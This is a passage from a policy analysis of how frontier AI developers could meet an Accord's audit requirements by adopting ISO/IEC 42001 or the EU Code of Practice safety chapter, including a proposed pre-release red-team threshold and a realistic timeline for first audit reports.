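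A developer could still borrow this method for an Accord audit if the criteria came from somewhere else. Quarterly tests by an outsider, combined with an accountant's examination of the surrounding controls, would be a good design. Quarterly testing would suit the pace of model releases much better than a yearly visit.

### What could be ready by the end of January

After the December meeting, the companies had 59 days to adopt standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is available now, and Anthropic and Google already hold certificates. A company without a certificate could hardly set up a management system, run it, audit it internally and pass a two-stage certification audit in that time, but it could adopt the text as its internal standard. The auditor would then have proper requirements on responsibilities, risk assessment and corrective action. The company would still have to write its own limits on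 catastrophic risk, which is the hardest part of the January task.

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice would be a better starting point. Its commitments on risk assessment and safeguards correspond closely to the Accord's first layer, those on internal assurance to the second, those on outside evaluators to the third, and those on board oversight to the fourth. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the chapter and should already have much of the evidence an auditor would request. Meta refused to sign and would presumably also object to adopting the chapter as an audit standard, but the Accord lets each company choose its own standard.

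A company that adopted the chapter would need to add what the chapter lacks. To define "sufficiently robust" safeguards, for example, an internal standard could require outside testers to make 1,000 attempts to get help with a pathogen before each release, using methods and tools agreed in advance, and bar the release if more than 50 succeed. Two auditors would reach the same result from the same records. The company could write such a rule in January without new research, although nobody could show that 50 is the right number. The company would also have to specify the version of the Code, the models covered (including those only staff use), how often the auditor returns, and what kind of statement follows each audit.

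Even then, useful results would take time, because an auditor can judge the design of a control as soon as the standard exists but must see the control operate for a period to judge whether it works. If a company adopted its standard on 31 January 2027 and the auditor examined the following six months, the first full report would arrive in August 2027 at the earliest. By then, a developer releasing major models as often as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025 would probably have released at least one more.
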